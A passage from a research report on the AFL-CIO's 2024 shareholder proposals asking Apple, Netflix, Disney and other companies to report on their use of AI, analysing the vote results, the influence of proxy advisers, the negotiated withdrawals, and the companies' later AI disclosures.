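The middle row is the most reliable, because Vanguard and BlackRock voted against and Berkshire's vote does not seem to be public. It is still approximate, since the holdings date from the end of 2022 and BlackRock had sole voting power over only about 916 million of its 1.03 billion shares. If BlackRock voted only those, support among the remaining shareholders falls to 49.8 percent. Excluding State Street, which also voted against, would raise that figure, but State Street held less than 5 percent of Apple and so does not appear in the company's list of major owners.

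About half of the remaining votes therefore supported the proposal, and perhaps somewhat more. Removing the biggest opponents and keeping supporters such as Norges and Legal & General would make any proposal look more popular, so this does not mean that the proposal really won. Morningstar's adjustment is fairer because it removes insiders, whereas Vanguard and BlackRock are outside investors with as much right to an opinion as anyone else. The calculation is more useful for showing where the AFL-CIO fund would need votes. Unless the largest index managers changed their minds, the fund would have to win a large majority of everyone else.

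### What ISS's advice added

ISS recommended the Apple proposal, and 37.5 percent of votes cast supported it. Some, perhaps most, of the shareholders who supported it would have done so anyway. To measure the effect of ISS's advice, we would need to know how the same shareholders would have voted if ISS had opposed the proposal.

In *The Role of Proxy Advisory Firms* (2016), Malenko and Shen studied advisory votes on executive pay in 2010 and 2011. At the time, ISS looked more closely at a company's pay if its share returns over both one and three years were below the median for its industry. Companies just below this cutoff were much like those just above it but more likely to get a negative recommendation, so comparing the two groups separates the effect of the advice from that of bad pay practices. They found that a negative recommendation reduced support by about 25 percentage points.

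*The Power of Proxy Advisors* (Choi, Fisch and Kahan, 2010) gives a much lower estimate. The study examined director elections and controlled for company and director characteristics that investors would care about regardless of ISS. With those controls, an ISS recommendation shifted only about 6 to 10 percent of votes. This method is weaker on cause and effect because it can control only for factors the researchers could measure. But it shows how much an adviser's apparent power can shrink after accounting for shareholders who object to the same things as the adviser.

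Ertimur, Ferri and Oesch (2013), in *Shareholder Votes and Proxy Advisors*, compared the two large advisers' recommendations on executive pay. A negative recommendation from ISS was associated with about 25 percentage points more opposition, and one from Glass Lewis with about 13. Both firms supported the Apple proposal, so even a reliable estimate of their combined effect on that vote would not show how much was due to ISS.

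Without ISS's support, the Apple proposal would have had about 28 to 32 percent if that support added 6 to 10 points, and about 12 or 13 percent if it added 25. The lower estimate of ISS's effect seems more plausible here, because all three studies are old and large managers have since built up their own voting teams. None of the studies was about AI or requests for a report, though.

Apple's shareholders also voted on four other shareholder proposals that day, which allows a rough comparison. A proposal on racial and gender pay gaps won 31 percent of votes cast, and the other three won less than 2 percent each. Evidently, a social disclosure request that investors took seriously could win close to a third of the vote. The AI proposal won six points more than the pay-gap proposal. If ISS opposed the pay-gap proposal, that difference would suggest that its advice mattered little. If ISS supported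 both, we can't use the comparison to judge its influence.

The closest comparison among AI proposals is Arjuna Capital's request for a report on misinformation. It won 21 percent at Microsoft, where both advisers opposed it, but 46 percent of the independent vote at Alphabet and 54 percent at Meta. The gap is about as large as the effect Malenko and Shen found. But the companies also differed. Aberdeen voted no at Microsoft because the company already published a lot about its AI risks, and yes at Meta because it doubted that Meta was ready for the volume of AI-generated content. ISS opposed the Microsoft proposal for much the same reason as Aberdeen, so shareholders could have voted the same way without ISS's advice.

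Some of the managers may have drawn on the same advice. Allianz Global Investors and Principal gave identically worded reasons for their Apple votes, as did Allianz and Candriam for their Netflix votes. A common source such as ISS would explain this. But Allianz backed all 15 AI proposals in Morningstar's study, including the one at Microsoft that ISS told its clients to oppose. It may have been using advice written for a more supportive policy than ISS's standard one, or borrowing an adviser's language for decisions it would have made anyway.

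The Netflix vote adds little evidence, because ISS's advice there is not public. The two results cannot show how many votes ISS changed, since there is no comparable case in which it gave the opposite advice. But ISS did not persuade the largest holders at Apple, where BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street all rejected its advice.

### Pressure on proxy advisers

Proxy advisers have faced growing political attacks in the United States since these votes. In 2025, Texas passed a law that requires them to warn clients when their advice is based on anything other than financial interests. That August, a federal judge blocked the state from enforcing it against ISS and Glass Lewis while the two firms challenged it in court.

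In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Protecting American Investors from Foreign-Owned and Politically-Motivated Proxy Advisors*. It told the SEC to review its rules on proxy advisers and the Federal Trade Commission to look into possible anticompetitive conduct, and it asked the Labor Department to consider stricter duties for firms that advise pension plans. "Foreign-owned" refers to the German majority owner of ISS and the Canadian owner of Glass Lewis. The order did not forbid anyone to buy their advice, and ISS still makes voting recommendations. Bloomberg Government's *ISS Tells Warner Bros. Investors to Vote Against CEO Pay Plan* (2026) reports that ISS urged Warner's shareholders to reject the company's pay package and five of its directors at the June 2026 meeting.

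Losing clients is probably a more direct threat to ISS's reach. In January 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that JPMorgan's asset management arm would stop using proxy advisers for its US votes and analyze the ballots with its own AI system, Proxy IQ. This would not have hurt the AFL-CIO in 2024, because JPMorgan voted against the proposals at Apple, Netflix and Warner, and for the Microsoft proposal that both advisers opposed. A filer loses more when ISS loses a client that usually follows its advice, and smaller institutions without their own voting teams are the most likely to follow it.

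## What did labor-linked investors gain from the votes?

The AFL-CIO fund made its clearest gains at Disney and Comcast, where it withdrew its proposals before a vote in return for agreements to disclose more about the companies' use of AI. Apple and Netflix each published AI guidelines some time after their votes, but they had other reasons to do so, and neither seems to have published the full report the fund wanted.

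### The campaign across five companies

The AFL-CIO filed more AI proposals than any other investor in the 2024 season, according to Cavé and colleagues. It asked Apple, Comcast, Disney, Netflix and Warner Bros. Discovery for an AI transparency report, and it filed the separate committee proposal at Amazon. The Comcast text, reproduced in PRI's *AI Transparency Report at Comcast Corp*, contains the same requests as the Netflix one, including the request about the board's role.

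AFL-CIO (2024) listed the proposals at Apple, Netflix and Warner among its 24 key votes for the season. Eight others concerned freedom of association, which includes workers' right to form unions, so AI was a fairly small part of the federation's program for shareholders.

Brandon Rees, the AFL-CIO's deputy director for corporations and capital markets, told CIO Dive that AI could improve workers' lives and that the federation wanted companies to adopt it "without detrimental effects on workers and their families." Kerber reported in *US regulator denies Apple, Disney bids to skip votes on AI* that Rees hoped the SEC staff's decisions would lead to agreements with Apple and Disney. Rees said such agreements would only bring the two companies into line with others such as Microsoft, which had announced a partnership with the AFL-CIO on AI a month earlier.

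The AFL-CIO used stronger language in its publicity than in its proposals. Treasury & Risk (2024) contrasted the proposals, which "merely" asked for reports, with a press release in which the federation warned of the "AI dehumanization of the American workforce."

The campaign also overlapped with the Hollywood strikes. The writers had settled in September 2023, but the performers, whose union SAG-AFTRA belongs to the AFL-CIO, were still on strike in October, when the fund sent its proposal to Disney. Michael Forsythe, an Apple store worker who had helped start a union drive in Oklahoma City, presented the proposal at Apple's annual meeting. He said he and his colleagues were worried about the company's expansion into AI.

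### How a losing vote can give a filer leverage

Even after losing a vote, the filer has a public count of the shareholders who rejected the board's advice, which it can use in private talks. Rathbones, a British investment manager that supported the Apple proposal, said it expected the result to lead Apple's board to engage further with concerned shareholders. Glass Lewis has since said in its 2025 US policy that boards generally should respond when a shareholder proposal wins more than about 30 percent.

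The filer can also resubmit a proposal the next year. Under Rule 14a-8, a company can omit a proposal on substantially the same subject for up to three years if support in the last vote was below 5 percent after one vote, 15 percent after two or 25 percent after three or more. The results at Apple and Netflix exceeded all three thresholds, so neither company could have used this ground to omit a new proposal from the fund. Another vote would have cost the fund very little and required the company to defend its position in public again.

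This threat is often most useful before a vote, when the company can still avoid an embarrassing count. In a negotiated withdrawal, the filer drops its proposal in return for a commitment from the company. The filer loses the publicity of a vote, but even a winning advisory vote would not guarantee that commitment.

The fund did not return to Apple's ballot in 2025. Morningstar's *What to Expect at Apple's Annual Meeting* (2025) describes four shareholder proposals, none from the AFL-CIO. The fund may have thought Apple had done enough, or it may have had other priorities.

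### The withdrawals at Disney and Comcast

Hudson (2024) reported both withdrawals on April 18 in *Shareholders push for big tech to report on human rights risks*. Cavé and colleagues suggest that high support for similar proposals may have encouraged the two agreements. The dates rule this out for Disney, unless the company was anticipating the results of future votes.

The SEC staff refused Disney's request on January 3, and Rees was still hoping for an agreement when he commented on the decision. Disney's *2024 Notice of Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2024), dated February 1, has room for only four ordinary shareholder proposals, numbered five to eight. The transcript in Disney's *2024 Annual Meeting of Shareholders* (2024) shows that these were about severance pay, political donations, gender-transition benefits and charitable partnerships. The AI proposal was therefore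 off the ballot by February 1, four weeks before Apple's shareholders voted. A Reuters story on the Apple vote, carried by NDTV, still said that Disney's shareholders would consider a similar proposal in April, and ESG Investor also expected a vote there.

The SEC staff's decision is a more likely cause, because it left Disney to choose between making a deal and facing a vote. Two investment firms, Trian and Blackwells, were also trying to replace some of Disney's directors at the same meeting, which gave the company good reason to settle smaller disputes with shareholders. New York City's pension funds had co-filed the AI proposal, and Disney would have wanted their votes in the board election.

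The Comcast withdrawal is harder to date. SHARE, a Canadian group that presses companies on social issues for investors, mentioned it in an article apparently from March 2024. Comcast therefore agreed before the Netflix and Warner votes in June, but possibly after the Apple vote, in which case the 37.5 percent result there may have helped.

The terms of the Disney and Comcast agreements do not seem to be public. The AFL-CIO said only that the companies would disclose more, and neither seems to have published anything that it linked to its agreement. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much the fund obtained or whether the companies kept their promises.

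SHARE's own agreement with the health insurer UnitedHealth Group is much easier for other investors to check because SHARE announced the terms. UnitedHealth promised to report in the next quarter on its ethical guidelines, governance, limits and complaint procedures for AI, and SHARE then withdrew a similar proposal without a vote. Cavé and colleagues found that UnitedHealth's sustainability report that May had a section on its uses of AI, its principles and an independent assessment of its AI program.

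### What Apple disclosed

At Apple's February 2024 meeting, chief executive Tim Cook promised to say more later that year about the company's plans for generative AI. SHARE credited the vote with "leading the CEO to announce improved disclosure." Rathbones called the promise a good sign.

The vote does not deserve much credit for Cook's statement about AI. He was talking about upcoming products, while the fund had asked about Apple's use of AI in its operations and any ethical guidelines. He had also told analysts on Apple's February 1 earnings call that the company would share details of its AI work later in the year. Investors were anxious about Apple falling behind its rivals in AI, which is enough to explain both statements.

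Apple later published something closer to what the fund wanted. When it announced its Apple Intelligence features in June 2024, it listed four principles for responsible AI: to give users helpful tools, represent them fairly, design with care and protect their privacy. It also said it did not train its foundation models, the large models behind these features, on users' private data. In July, within five months of the vote, Apple signed the White House's voluntary commitments on AI. The fund had previously told the SEC that Apple had neither published guidelines nor signed the commitments.

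The product launch explains Apple's principles better than the vote does, although the timing is consistent with some influence from the vote. Apple was about to put generative AI on its customers' phones and had to persuade them that it was safe. Publishing such principles was also becoming more common. SHARE cites a 2023 study by the World Benchmarking Alliance, a nonprofit that ranks companies on social issues, in which 44 of 200 digital technology companies disclosed their AI principles, more than in earlier years. The vote may have led Apple to write its principles down sooner, but Apple does not seem to have said so.

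### What Netflix disclosed

In August 2025, 14 months after its vote, Netflix published guidance on generative AI for the production companies that make its films and series. Netflix told them to avoid recreating recognizable features of copyrighted material they don't own, and to use tools that don't store or train on production data. They also must not use AI to replace performances or union-covered work without consent. Riskier uses, such as creating a digital copy of a performer, need Netflix's written approval.

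The guidance is close to the fund's position on performers' consent. But the 2023 union contracts already had rules on consent for digital copies of performers, and Netflix had to protect itself against copyright claims. These are stronger reasons for the guidance than a losing vote more than a year earlier.

| Request | Apple | Netflix |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Report on AI in business operations | Partly met: Apple described its AI models and features, but not uses such as hiring or the supply chain | Partly met: the guidance covers productions, but not the rest of the business |
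| Any ethical guidelines | Largely met: four principles, though they are very general | Partly met: guidance for production partners, but not the internal guidelines Netflix mentioned in 2024 |
| The board's role in overseeing AI | Not requested | Not met by the guidance |

The biggest gap in both companies' disclosures is how they use AI on their own employees. The AFL-CIO had warned of biased employment decisions and mass layoffs, but an investor could not learn from Apple's principles or Netflix's guidance whether the company uses AI to screen job applicants or plans to cut jobs because of it. The disclosures mostly cover customers, copyright and performers, where the companies had commercial or legal reasons to explain themselves.

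### Other labor and public pension filings

The International Brotherhood of Teamsters, a union that left the AFL-CIO in 2005, filed a proposal that dealt more directly with jobs. Its General Fund asked the restaurant chain Chipotle to report on the principles it would use to address and measure the effects of AI and automation on its workforce. Cavé and colleagues put support at between 10 and 20 percent, well below the results at Apple and Netflix. Unions also filed proposals, mainly about climate strategy but also covering automation, at the truck-leasing company Ryder System and the waste company Republic Services.

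New York City's pension funds, which invest for public employees, got very little from the vote at Paramount, where one shareholder controlled the outcome. They had more success at Disney, where they co-filed a proposal.

Cavé and colleagues expected the results and withdrawals of 2024 to encourage more filings by union funds, but the AFL-CIO does not seem to have run another AI campaign on the same scale. AFL-CIO (2025) lists 23 key votes for the following season, and only one, at the ride-hailing company Lyft, is about AI. The list doesn't include the proposal's text or its filer, so the AFL-CIO may not have filed it. The federation has also taken its concerns directly to employers and lawmakers through its "Workers First Initiative on AI."

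### The 2025 Apple vote and the 2026 Walmart vote

The next AI proposal at Apple came from the National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group that asked for a yearly report on the risks of "unethical or improper usage of external data" in training Apple's AI. The group was worried about personal information and copyrighted works, and much of its argument was about Apple's partner OpenAI. PRI's *Report on Ethical AI Data Acquisition and Usage at Apple Inc* records 11.57 percent support for the proposal.

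That is less than a third of what the AFL-CIO fund won a year earlier, but investors had not necessarily lost interest in AI. The new request was narrower and assumed misconduct, and Apple had more to cite in reply. Morningstar reports that Apple pointed to its responsible AI principles and said it already provided the information. Analysts at Sustainalytics, Morningstar's sustainability research arm, thought more transparency about AI would benefit Apple but still advised a vote against, partly because Apple had said it did not train its models on users' private data. Apple's 2024 disclosures therefore helped it resist the next request.

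In June 2026, the United for Respect Education Fund, a worker advocacy group, asked Walmart for a report on AI and the company's workforce, using nearly the same wording as the Teamsters had at Chipotle. In its *Notice of Exempt Solicitation Pursuant to Rule 14a-103* (2026), the group argued that Walmart had described its board's oversight without giving the measures the board used. It wanted job counts before and after automation, injury rates at automated sites, retraining results and bias audits.

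The group also surveyed Walmart workers. Nearly 70 percent did not trust the company to put their well-being first when introducing AI, and 54 percent reported staff cuts at their workplace after automation. The group was campaigning on the issue when it ran the survey, so the workers who answered may have been unhappier than most. Ava Williams, an overnight worker in Spokane, spoke for the proposal at the meeting. According to Reuters' *Walmart investors reject AI workplace report* (2026), she blamed standards set with AI for "injuries, burnout, and high turnover." A Walmart training executive said separately that the company emphasized responsible use and human judgment.

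Walmart (2026) reported preliminary support of 4.95 percent for the AI proposal. ISS's advice on it does not seem to be public. The Walton family owns about 45 percent of Walmart, and if it voted against, support among the other shareholders was about 10 percent. The other three shareholder proposals at the meeting received between 1.87 and 6.63 percent, so the low support was not specific to AI.

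The result is also just under the 5 percent a proposal needs on its first vote to be safe from exclusion the next year. The SEC's calculation leaves out abstentions, so if Walmart's preliminary figure includes them, the official figure could be slightly above 5 percent.

### Do labor funds want returns or bargaining power?

Critics of labor funds argue that they use shareholder proposals to pressure employers at the expense of other shareholders. Rinkerman (2025), in *AI Proxy Wars*, groups AI proposals with legislation and union agreements as attempts to control how companies use AI. He notes that filers often present these proposals in terms of ethics and social policy.

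There is good evidence for the general suspicion that labor-linked investors use their shareholdings to serve union interests. *Corporate Governance Objectives of Labor Union Shareholders* (Agrawal, 2012) found that after several unions left the AFL-CIO in 2005, the federation's funds became less likely to oppose directors at companies whose workers it no longer represented. *Opportunistic Proposals by Union Shareholders* (Matsusaka, Ozbas and Yi, 2019) found that unions, unlike other shareholders, filed more proposals in years when their labor contracts were expiring.

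The AI campaign partly fits this pattern, since the fund filed proposals at studios during a strike over AI. A detailed report could have helped the entertainment unions prepare for their next contract talks, due in 2026. But the votes at Netflix and Warner came months after the strikes ended, and the fund asked for information that other investors also wanted.

Rees (2025), in *Testimony of Brandon J. Rees*, gave Congress the AFL-CIO's general reply. Federal law requires the people who run private pension plans to act solely in the interest of the plans' members. Rees described retirement savings as workers' deferred wages, which would give unions a strong reason to want good returns. He also argued that investors can't cleanly separate financial goals from other ones, because an investment that helps a company grow usually helps its employees too.

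Rees cited four works to support his claim that shareholder proposals create long-term value, but only one is specifically about unions, so they do little to counter Agrawal's findings. His account of the pension rules is more useful. Under a long-standing interpretation, plans may consider side benefits such as job creation when the options serve their members' financial interests equally well. An inexpensive report that leaves out trade secrets could meet that standard even if it also helped unions. A demand to keep writers' jobs regardless of cost would be much harder to justify, and the fund came close to making one in its supporting statements.

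Other shareholders could support the fund's request without trusting its motives. Norway's sovereign wealth fund and Legal & General both backed the request, and neither had contracts to negotiate with Hollywood's unions.
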